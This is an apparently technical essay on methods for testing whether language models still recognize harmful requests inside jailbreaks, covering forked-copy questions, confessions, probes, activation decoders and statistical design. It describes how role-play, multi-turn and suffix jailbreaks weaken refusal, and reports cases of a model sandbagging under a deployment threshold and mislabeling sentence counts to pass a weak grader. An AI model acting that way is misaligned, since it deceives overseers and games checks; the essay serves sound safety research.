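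As it stands, the task doesn't measure recognition inside an attack. The words "User wants to" turn the request into reported speech, so the model reads about a request instead of receiving one. This partly removes the request from its original context, as quoting a jailbreak in a fresh conversation does. The steering experiments also used plain requests. To adapt the task, a researcher would keep the attack's wording intact and add the inversion question after it in a forked copy of the conversation.

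Even with plain requests, the small models sometimes ignored the question and answered the request, and Zhao and colleagues had to adapt the template to each model. Models would presumably ignore the question more often under an attack that pushes them to answer. A score could still be computed from the probabilities of "Certainly" and "No", but the difference between them would mean little if both words were very unlikely.

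### When the question creates the recognition

The main weakness of asking is that the question may create the recognition it is meant to detect, because the copy measures J(x, a + question). A model continuing a story about an intelligence briefing may not have recognized the harm until someone asked about it. Ding and colleagues' results support this concern, since an instruction to judge safety moved jailbreak prompts toward the harmful side in all three models they examined.

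The researcher can check whether the question changes the model's behavior by letting each forked copy answer the request after giving its verdict, then comparing the copies' refusal rate with the originals'. Suppose the model refuses in 10 of 100 original conversations, while the copies call 80 of the requests harmful. If the copies then refuse 70 requests, the question has changed how the model treats them, and the 80 verdicts are weak evidence about the originals. If the copies refuse only 12, the question had little effect on behavior, and the verdicts are more likely to apply to the originals.

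A similar refusal rate does not prove that the question left recognition unchanged. If the attack has stopped recognition from leading to refusal, the question could create recognition without increasing refusals. A higher refusal rate is also ambiguous, as it is after a safety reminder.

The model may also refuse because it has just written a verdict and is trying to stay consistent with it. To reduce this effect, the researcher can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and then insert a fixed, neutral reply in place of the verdict. Another copy of the attack should contain an unrelated question of the same length and form, such as whether the message mentions a city. If refusals rise just as much after that question, the interruption itself weakened the attack. Testing matched benign requests under the same attack would show whether the harm question makes the model refuse harmless requests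 too.

### Admissions requested after an answer

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a model trained to answer questions about its own conduct. After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it to write a confession, which lists the instructions and policies the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer complied with each, and notes any uncertainty. During training, a separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation couldn't lower the reward for the answer itself, so the model had less incentive to hide one.

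OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to induce misbehavior. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. As OpenAI words it, that is a share of all cases, not just those in which the model broke its instructions. If the model had broken its instructions in 20% of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its violations.

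Most failures to confess came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. If the same were true of jailbreaks, a failure to confess would suggest that the model hadn't recognized the harm. However, OpenAI's description of the tests mentions scheming, exploiting a grader, breaking instructions and making things up, but not jailbreaks. A jailbreak also stays in the context when the system message arrives, so it could influence the confession as well as the answer.

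In one example, a reader couldn't tell from the confession alone what the model had recognized before answering and what it discovered later. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled each sentence with the required number, whatever the real count was, and a weak grader accepted the labels. The model then admitted in its confession that it had failed. It had noted in its reasoning before the answer that the counts might not be exact, so it recognized part of the problem in advance. But it also said in the confession that the first sentence does not appear to have 12 words, which it seems to have found by checking afterwards.

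A follow-up, *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), compared confessions before and after this training. Even before training, the model rarely confessed to misbehavior when it had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state that it had failed an objective and less likely to say that it was unsure. A vague reply to a question about harm from a model without this training is therefore weak evidence that the model missed the harm. However, training may also have made the model better at checking its answers, not just more willing to report what it found.

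Results got worse on a test of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The prompt said developers would not deploy the model if it scored above 50%. In many of the apparent failures, the model admitted to submitting wrong answers but not that it did so to stay under the limit. Similarly, a jailbroken model might admit that its answer broke a policy without revealing whether it had recognized this beforehand. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and leave out the rest.

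They point out that a confessing model can use attention to draw on the hidden states from its original answer, including information it never wrote down. They have not yet measured how much this helps, and suggest comparing a model's confessions about its own transcripts with its confessions about another model's. If the model were no more accurate about its own transcripts, rereading the text would be enough to explain its confessions.

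### Training a probe outside the attack

A probe adds no text, so it can't prompt the model to recognize harm. But a probe trained on plain requests may learn to detect an upcoming refusal rather than harm, since the two usually occur together in those examples.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) deliberately created the same ambiguity, but about truth instead of harm. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic mistakes when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for example, models given a Bob prompt accepted sums whose first digit was one too high. The researchers made 96 such models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions.

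They trained probes only on Alice prompts, where the correct answer and the model's answer are the same, and then tested them on Bob prompts, where the two differ. To score a probe, they calculated how much of the gap between a poor and a good predictor it recovered:

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{A - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}{A_{\mathrm{ceiling}} - A_{\mathrm{floor}}}$$

*A* is the probe's AUROC for telling true from false. The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's labels on Bob prompts, and the ceiling is that of a probe trained on correct labels with Alice prompts. The best method showed the model each question with both possible answers and trained a logistic regression on the two hidden states. This method recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling. It still recovered 75% when trained only on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions, with an AUROC of 0.79 between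 a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

A probe trained in a trustworthy context can still track the truth when the model's answers are false. This worked best in the middle layers. In later layers, probes sometimes tracked the model's answer instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing reaches 95% of its best value, measured in the training context. A researcher can apply this rule to a harm probe without labeled attacks.

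The result is encouraging for harm probes, but the context changed far less than it does in a jailbreak. The prompts differed mainly in a single name, whereas a role-play or a twenty-turn conversation changes most of what the model reads. Harm also depends on context in a way that arithmetic doesn't. The flipped readings in Lampinen and colleagues' long conversations show that transfer can fail badly even for truth.

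Zhao and colleagues trained their monitor on 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests outside any attack, then tested it on jailbreaks. The test also included plain harmful requests that the models had accepted without any attack. The monitor flagged 93.9% of these plain requests in Llama-2-7B, but only 59.3% in Llama-3-8B and 54.6% in Qwen2-7B.

The monitor detected only 53.5% of template attacks on Qwen2, but it missed almost as many harmful requests with no template around them, so the templates may not explain the low rate. The requests came from different sources, so the similarity may be a coincidence. Even so, a low probe reading during an attack is weak evidence about the attack's effect unless the same probe reads higher on plain requests that the model also accepts.

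### Training a probe inside the attack

If an attack changes how harm appears in the hidden states, a probe trained on plain requests will miss the harm. Mallen and colleagues' models show how large this loss can be. On hard questions, a probe trained with correct labels on Bob prompts reached an AUROC of 0.862, almost the same as the 0.867 for Alice prompts, so the hidden states under Bob held nearly all the information. The best probe trained on easy Alice questions reached only 0.79 on the hard Bob questions. Some of that shortfall comes from the harder questions and the choice of layer, but missing information isn't needed to explain any of it.

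One way to measure recognition inside a jailbreak is to train a probe on harmful requests placed inside the attack. The harmless examples must then be matched benign requests inside the same attack, or the probe could detect the attack's wrapper rather than harm.

A probe trained inside the attack has the opposite weakness. Because the researcher supplies the labels, the probe may learn to infer harm from the subject matter in the hidden states, even if the model never made that judgment itself. Its success shows that the information is available, but doesn't establish that J(x, a) = 1. A simple linear probe is safer than a large neural network, which can compute more of the judgment itself.

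The researcher should also hold out whole attack types, for instance by training on nine and testing on the tenth. A random split puts prompts from every attack type in both the training and test sets, so a probe can do well by memorizing how each attack looks.

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts based on 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, and tested them on five models. They trained probes on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attack would succeed. With a random train-test split, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three models and at least 70% for Gemma and Qwen.

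They then took the ten most successful attacks and repeatedly trained on all but one. The table gives the average accuracy on the attack left out, for three kinds of probe:

| Model | Linear | Transformer | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 47% | 61% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62% | 56% | 55% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% | 62% | 55% |
| Ministral-8B | 79% | 76% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% | 48% | 51% |

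On many individual attacks, the probes did worse than guessing. Only Ministral, which had no specific safety training, gave consistently better results. Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

These probes predict whether an attack succeeds, not whether the request is harmful, so their results don't show that models recognize harm differently under each attack. Because all 300 requests were harmful, a perfect harm probe would have given the same output for every attempt and couldn't have predicted which ones succeeded. Success also depends on whether the model refuses and whether it understood the attack well enough to produce a harmful answer.

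A probe could do well on known attacks without detecting anything about the request, because success rates varied widely between attacks. In Ministral, the median attack succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%. A probe that only identified the attack could often predict the outcome correctly from that attack's usual success rate, but it would have no such rate for a new attack.

The accuracy figures may also make transfer look worse than it is. The held-out sets seem to include every attempt with the attack left out of training, so successes and failures may not be balanced as they were in training. A new attack could also shift every score past the probe's fixed boundary without changing the order of the scores. AUROC depends only on that order, so it would show whether this had happened.

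Kirch and colleagues also tested whether the features their probes had found affect behavior. They shifted hidden states in the direction that the small neural network associated with success or failure, and measured how often the models complied with plain harmful requests. Average compliance was 21.0% without a shift, 41.0% with a shift toward success, and 4.8% with a shift toward failure. The probes had therefore picked up features that influence compliance, but changing only the refusal signal would have the same effect.

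The transfer results are more useful as a caution about how to test harm probes than as evidence about harm recognition. A probe that scores well on a random split may still fail on a new attack, so a harm probe needs its own test on held-out attacks, with matched benign requests.

### Putting hidden states into words

A probe detects only what it was trained to detect. An activation decoder is a language model that takes another model's hidden states as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), the researcher runs a prompt through the target model, records hidden states at chosen tokens, and inserts them into the decoder's prompt in place of placeholder tokens, along with a question. The decoder is usually a copy of the target model with some extra training.

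For a jailbreak, the researcher could ask in words whether the model considers the request harmful. The question never enters the attacked conversation, so it can't create recognition there, and it interferes no more than a probe does.

*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of method to jailbreaks. An encoder reduces the hidden state of each token in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to 16 active concepts from a dictionary of 32,768. A decoder receives only those concepts and a question to answer. The researchers trained the system first to predict web text, then to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user, such as whether the user was married. The researchers report that the system detects jailbreaks and reveals an awareness of them that Llama cannot put into words when asked.

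If that holds up, a model's failure to mention an attack is poor evidence that it didn't notice one. But a model may notice a prompt's odd form without judging the request inside it, so noticing a jailbreak isn't the same as recognizing harm.

The decoder may also make the harm judgment itself. In Huang and colleagues' illustration, the active concepts have labels such as "explosives" and "violence", which describe subject matter. Their decoder is a lightly modified copy of Llama, so it can infer that a prompt about these subjects is probably harmful even if the attacked model did not.

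A decoder might even reconstruct most of the prompt from the hidden states and then judge the recovered text. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) call this text inversion in *Building Better Activation Oracles* and say that it makes decoders hard to evaluate. It would defeat the purpose of using a decoder to measure harm recognition, because the judgment would be made in a separate context by a second model that the attack was not controlling.

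A researcher could test whether a decoder reports the target model's judgment or recovers the text and judges it afresh by changing the model's judgment without changing the prompt. Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request, as in the reply-inversion task, does this. The decoder's answer should change if it reports the model's judgment and stay the same if it judges the text itself, provided the edit leaves the text recoverable.

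A decoder's "no" is also hard to interpret, because a concept can be present in the hidden states without the decoder being able to put it into words. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) draws this distinction and describes fine-tuned decoders with blind spots for particular concepts. A "yes" may be unreliable too, since Bauer and colleagues list made-up and vague answers among the main problems of current decoders. Their improved training made decoders noticeably easier to use but only slightly more capable.

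Forced choices may help here too. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier tests on safety tasks, which suggested that yes-or-no answers or probability scores give more signal than free replies. It also warns that a decoder's stated confidence may not reflect its internal uncertainty, so a confident sentence about what the attacked model "believes" deserves little extra weight.

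| Method | What it adds to the attacked context | What it can miss or distort | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question before the answer | The question and verdict | What the model would have done without the question | Ordinary chat |
| Question after the answer | The model's own answer, then the question | When recognition began; harm that leniency hides | Ordinary chat |
| Question in a forked copy | Nothing to the original; the question to the copy | Whether the question created the recognition | Ability to duplicate a conversation |
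| "Yes" and "no" probabilities in a forked copy | The same as any question in a copy | Judgment masked by a lean toward agreeing | Token probabilities |
| Instruction to leave the role, in a forked copy | An instruction that undoes part of the attack, in the copy only | The judgment that held inside the role | Ability to duplicate a conversation |
| Confession | The model's own answer, then a system message | When recognition began; anything the report doesn't ask about | System messages, and ideally a model trained to confess |
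| Probe trained on plain requests | Nothing | Harm that looks different inside the attack | Hidden states |
| Probe trained inside attacks | Nothing | Harm in new types of attack; whether the model itself made the judgment | Hidden states and labeled attacks with matched benign requests |
| Activation decoder | Nothing | Concepts it can't put into words; whether the judgment is its own | Hidden states and a trained decoder |

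## How should an experiment test whether the judgment carries over?

An experiment needs the model's verdict on each request both in a fresh conversation and inside the attack. If every request is harmful and these are the only two contexts, a changed verdict has several possible causes. The model may flag anything that looks like a jailbreak, judge less accurately in any long prompt, or answer differently the second time. A good design includes a comparison to test each of these explanations.

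### The conditions

The researcher pairs each harmful request with a matched benign one. The model judges both requests alone, inside the attack, and inside a harmless context of the same length and style. For the attack condition, the researcher asks for the verdict in a forked copy of the conversation and uses an untouched copy to see whether the model complies.

| Part of the design | Alternative explanation it tests |
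|---|---|
| Harmful request judged alone | The model doesn't recognize this request as harmful in any context |
| Matched benign request in every context | The model flags the topic or the wrapper, whatever the request asks for |
| Harmless context of equal length and style | Any long or unusual prompt would have changed the verdict |
| Compliance recorded in an untouched copy | The question about harm changed what the model did |
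| Repeated samples | The verdict changed by chance |
| Attack types held out | The method works only on the attacks used to develop it |

Judging a request "alone" should mean that a user sends the plain request and the question about harm follows in the same place as in the attack. If the researcher instead quotes the request as material to classify, the question's position changes along with the context, and position can change a verdict by itself. The researcher should also try several wordings of the question to check whether the result depends on one phrase. Khullar and colleagues tried three versions of their fresh-context question, with phrases such as "judge this fairly", and found only minor differences.

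The harmless context is the hardest part to write. For a role-play attack, it could cast the model as a museum guide preparing a tour. The request would appear as a visitor's question, and the response rules would be as long as the attacker's. For a multi-turn attack, it could be the same number of turns about an unrelated subject. For a suffix, random tokens are enough, as in Arditi and colleagues' experiment. An attack that hides the request in code has no obvious equivalent, because the format itself hides the request.

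The harmless context should match the attack in format as well as length. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, a story that was clearly fiction changed the model's readings much less than a conversation did, so a story would be a poor control for a conversation. The researcher should also confirm that the model refuses harmful requests about as often in the harmless context as it does without one, because a context that makes the model refuse less often is itself a jailbreak.

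The benign requests also need checking. Chowdhury and colleagues wrote theirs by hand, without independent validation, and later found two defective pairs among the 520 based on AdvBench. In one pair the "benign" request was still harmful, and in the other it was malformed. Removing both pairs changed the effects they rechecked by at most 0.81 percentage points, but this doesn't show whether the other pairs are sound.

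Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes-or-no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was true. They filtered the questions by hand so that the answers were clear and there were as many yeses as noes. A researcher could produce pairs of harmful and benign requests in a similar way, then ask people who don't know which version is which to label them. The researcher should drop any pair that people don't label consistently before the model judges it, since dropping pairs afterwards could favor the expected result.

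Whoever scores compliance should also not know which requests are harmful. The automated judge in Chowdhury and colleagues' study received each request with a tag saying whether it was harmful or benign, which could have influenced borderline decisions. However, they calculated that at least 145 of the judge's 516 labels would have to change to erase the effect of their edit to three attention heads in Llama. For one much smaller effect, only three labels would have to change.

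Repeated samples show how much verdicts vary when the context stays the same. Suppose a model flags a certain request 90% of the time, both alone and inside an attack. If a researcher takes one verdict from each context, the two will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), and the researcher could mistake this for a failure of carry-over. Taking the majority of five verdicts in each context reduces the disagreement to about 2%. Compliance also needs repeated samples, since a model may answer a request in six of ten runs of the same attack and refuse it in the other four. Chowdhury and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, which removes this variation but also hides how close each decision was.

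The researcher should choose the question, the cutoff and any probe settings on some attack types and test them on others. Chowdhury and colleagues chose the settings for their component edits on about a quarter of the request pairs, then kept them fixed. This tests whether an edit works on other requests in the same attack wrappers, but not whether it works in an unfamiliar kind of attack. The researcher should also report results separately for each attack type, because an average could combine suffixes that leave the judgment unchanged with persuasion that reverses it.

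### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher tests one role-play wrapper on 200 harmful requests and a benign match for each. The hit rate is the share of harmful requests that the model flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of benign requests that it flags.

| Context | Harmful flagged | Benign flagged | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
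| Alone | 190 | 10 | 0.90 | 3.29 |
| Harmless context | 180 | 30 | 0.75 | 2.32 |
| Inside the wrapper | 150 | 110 | 0.20 | 0.55 |

Inside the wrapper, the model flags 75% of the harmful requests, down from 95%, and 55% of the benign ones, up from 5%. Most of its flags there seem to be a response to the wrapper, since a request's harmful aim raises the flagging rate by only 20 percentage points. A study that used only harmful requests would not measure the rise in flagged benign requests, and might conclude that the model's recognition of harm mostly carried over. The harmless context also makes the model worse at telling the requests apart, but much less than the attack does.

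The last column uses *d′* (d-prime), which Gondil applied to predicted refusals. The measure assumes that each request produces some amount of internal evidence of harm, and that the model flags the request when the evidence exceeds a cutoff. The evidence varies from request to request, forming one bell curve for harmful requests and another for benign ones. The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is

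$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = z(0.75) - z(0.55) = 0.674 - 0.126 = 0.55$$

At 0.55, the curves overlap heavily. A companion measure, *c*, gives the position of the cutoff:

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{hit rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

The model's response bias is 0 when it judges the requests alone and −0.40 when it judges them inside the wrapper. A negative value means a lean toward saying "harmful". Inside the wrapper, the model in the example is more inclined to flag requests and worse at choosing which ones to flag.

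Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the hit rate is simpler than computing *d′*, but Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) warn in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* that the result still mixes ability with bias. Suppose a model has a hit rate of 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10 outside an attack, and rates of 0.99 and 0.40 inside it. The difference falls from 0.80 to 0.59, but *d′* is about 2.6 in both contexts, so a lower cutoff could explain the whole change without any loss of recognition.

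That conclusion assumes that both curves are normal and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that *d′* is free of bias only under those assumptions, and that yes-or-no answers aren't enough to test them. Equal width is doubtful here because harmful requests range from blunt to subtle, so the evidence may vary more among them than among benign ones. The formula also fails when a model flags all or none of the requests, because *z* is then infinite. A common fix is to replace a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2*N*), where *N* is the number of requests, and a rate of 0 with 1/(2*N*).

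The wrong assumptions can reverse a comparison. *Measuring memory is harder than you think* (Brady, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) shows this with two hypothetical people taking a memory test. Tim recognizes 90% of the objects he has seen but also claims to recognize 50% of the new ones. John's figures are 80% and 15%. Tim has the better memory and just says "old" more readily, yet every common measure, including *d′*, ranks John's memory higher. If Tim said "old" only when fairly sure, his figures would be 85% and 10%, better than John's on both counts, but the yes-or-no answers alone can't reveal this.

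Brady and colleagues recommend graded ratings or forced choices between two items. With a language model, the relative probabilities of "yes" and "no" can serve as the rating, and the researcher can calculate an AUROC from them in each context without assuming that the ratings are normally distributed. A forced choice would put a harmful request and its match in the same prompt and ask which is more harmful, but adding a second request changes the attack. The researcher can instead score each request in its own copy of the attack and count how often the harmful one scores higher.

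### Which verdicts changed

The totals in the example don't show how many individual verdicts changed. For the 200 harmful requests, suppose the counts are:

| | Flagged inside | Not flagged inside |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged alone** | 145 | 45 |
| **Not flagged alone** | 5 | 5 |

The wrapper removed 45 flags and added 5. McNemar's test asks whether an imbalance like this could be due to chance:

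$$\chi^2 = \frac{(45 - 5)^2}{45 + 5} = 32$$

If the wrapper had no overall effect, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, and the statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. The formula leaves out the 150 unchanged verdicts because they give no information about the direction of change. *TRIAGE* (2026), which covers the assessment of clinical AI models, describes the same test as a way to compare two classifiers on one dataset. Here, the two classifiers are the same model in two contexts.

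With 50 changed verdicts and such a large imbalance, every version of the test gives the same answer. The choice of version matters when few verdicts change, as often happens when each attack type is analyzed separately. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives a medical example in which seven patients changed in one direction and one in the other. The ordinary formula gave a *p*-value of 0.034, but the exact test, which many textbooks recommend for small samples, gave 0.070.

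Fagerland and colleagues compared the versions in 9,595 scenarios with a 5% significance level. The exact test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. The ordinary formula's false positive rate exceeded 5% in 29% of scenarios, but was never above 5.37%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, whose false positive rate never exceeded 5%. When the split is uneven, this version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided *p*-value. It gives a *p*-value of 0.039 in the medical example.

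The test assumes that the requests are independent. Counting five identical samples of each request as separate requests would raise the statistic from 32 to 160 without adding any evidence. Each request should therefore contribute one verdict per context, such as the majority verdict across its samples.

A low McNemar statistic doesn't establish carry-over either. If the wrapper had removed 25 flags and added 25, the statistic would be 0, even though a quarter of the verdicts would have changed. The researcher should also report the carry-over rate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same. For the harmful requests, it is 150 of 200, or 75%. If the wrapper added 102 flags to the benign requests and removed 2, their rate is only 96 of 200, or 48%.

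### How much knowing compliance remains

In the untouched copies, the model answered 120 of the 200 harmful requests and refused the rest. It had judged 114 of those 120 harmful when it was given them without the attack. A researcher who assumed that this judgment carried over would report that in 95% of successful attacks, the model judged the request harmful during the attack but still answered it.

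In the forked copies of the attack, the model flagged only 80 of the 120 requests, or 67%. The claim now covers 34 fewer requests, although the same model judged the same ones.

Some of those 80 flags are probably false alarms that happened to fall on harmful requests, because the model flags 55% of benign requests in this wrapper. Let *R* be the share of the answered requests that the model really recognized as harmful, *F* the share it flagged and *g* the false-alarm rate. Suppose the model always flags a request it recognizes, and flags the rest as often as it flags benign ones. Then

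$$F = R + (1 - R)g, \qquad R = \frac{F - g}{1 - g} = \frac{0.667 - 0.55}{1 - 0.55} = 0.26$$

The estimate is now 26%, or about 31 of the 120 requests.

| Basis for the claim | Answered requests | Share of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged alone | 114 | 95% |
| Flagged inside the attack | 80 | 67% |
| Flagged inside, corrected for false alarms | about 31 | 26% |

The correction estimates that the model recognized 31 requests, but it can't identify which ones. The estimate is also imprecise, because dividing by 0.45 magnifies any error in the two rates. With samples of this size, a rough 95% confidence interval for *R* runs from 4% to 48%, if we treat the two rates as independent. That doesn't justify claiming that the model usually recognized the requests or that it almost never did.

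The false-alarm rate should come from benign requests that the model answered, since the harmful group also contains only answered requests. Suppose the model refused 20 benign requests and had flagged 17 of them. That leaves 180 answered requests, of which it flagged 93, or 52%. Using that rate raises the estimate of *R* to 31%.

The formula assumes that a model either recognizes the harm or has no information about it and guesses. Brady and colleagues criticize this assumption in memory research, where evidence usually comes in degrees. It also conflicts with the assumption behind *d′*, so the two methods can give very different answers. If evidence of harm is graded and the curves are equally wide, the model would flag about 9% of the answered requests under a stricter cutoff that gave the same 5% false-alarm rate as when it judged requests alone. This figure measures something different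 from *R*, so it isn't a better estimate of *R*, but it shows how much the result depends on what counts as recognition.

Even the corrected 26% comes from copies in which someone asked about harm, and the question itself may have created the recognition. Without other evidence that it didn't, the researcher can say only that the model could distinguish about 31 requests when asked, not that it knowingly complied with them.

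### What restoring a signal adds

Verdicts and compliance rates can show that a model recognized a request as harmful but didn't refuse it, but they can't show why. Changing one internal signal during the attack while keeping the prompt the same can help explain this. If refusal returns, as it did in Chowdhury and colleagues' repair experiment, the signal influences refusal, but it could be a tendency to refuse or a reaction to some feature of the wrapper rather than a judgment of harm.

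Every such experiment needs a check on benign requests. Suppose the researcher adds the same shift to the hidden states of every request, and the model then refuses more benign ones. The shift could represent either harm or refusal, since a harm signal should also make the model refuse benign requests. In either case, the restored refusals of harmful requests are no evidence that the model had recognized the harm by itself.

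A shift that restores refusal almost only for harmful requests, as at Llama's layer 12, is better evidence that the model still recognized harm during the attack. Copying hidden states from another run is less informative. When Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads, harmful requests received outputs computed for harmful requests without the scenario, and benign requests received outputs computed for benign ones. The edit restored refusal selectively, but the information that distinguished the two groups may have come from the other run, where the attack affected the model less.

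The copying experiment shows that these particular heads matter. Copying them from the run without the scenario to the run with it reduced harmful help by 56.2 percentage points, and copying random groups of heads of the same size did not reproduce the effect. Copying in the opposite direction raised harmful help by only 20.5 points, so the heads seem more able to block the attack than to cause it.

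To distinguish a harm signal from a refusal signal, the researcher can repeat the edit in a forked copy that contains a question about harm. As in the reply-inversion task, the answer that means "harmful" shouldn't resemble a refusal. An edit that changes refusals but not harm verdicts probably acts on refusal alone. If both change in the expected direction, the signal is more likely to be part of the judgment, though the edit may have created a judgment that was absent during the attack.

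Refusal rates alone don't show how an edit affects answers to benign requests. Under the military wrapper, 81.8% of Gemma's unedited answers to benign requests were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant, and only 9.3% were useful. Steering at one layer raised refusal of these requests from 1.6% to 100%, yet the share of useful answers also rose, to 43.4%, because a refusal can include helpful alternatives. Since the unedited model answered so badly, these results can't show whether the edit would preserve ordinary helpfulness. Testing that requires a setting in which the unedited model answers benign requests well.

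### What a paper should report

- The full text of each context, the exact question about harm and its place in the chat template.
- How the researchers wrote and checked the benign matches, and which pairs they dropped.
- Hit and false-alarm rates in each context, with *d′* or AUROC and confidence intervals.
- A table of verdicts alone and inside the attack for each attack type, with the carry-over rate and McNemar's test.
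- Compliance in untouched copies, cross-tabulated with the verdicts, and how accurately the judge scored it.
- The number of samples per request and how often repeated verdicts disagreed.
- Which attack types the researchers used to choose their settings and which they held out.
- For any intervention, its effects on refusal, verdicts and answer quality for both harmful and benign requests.
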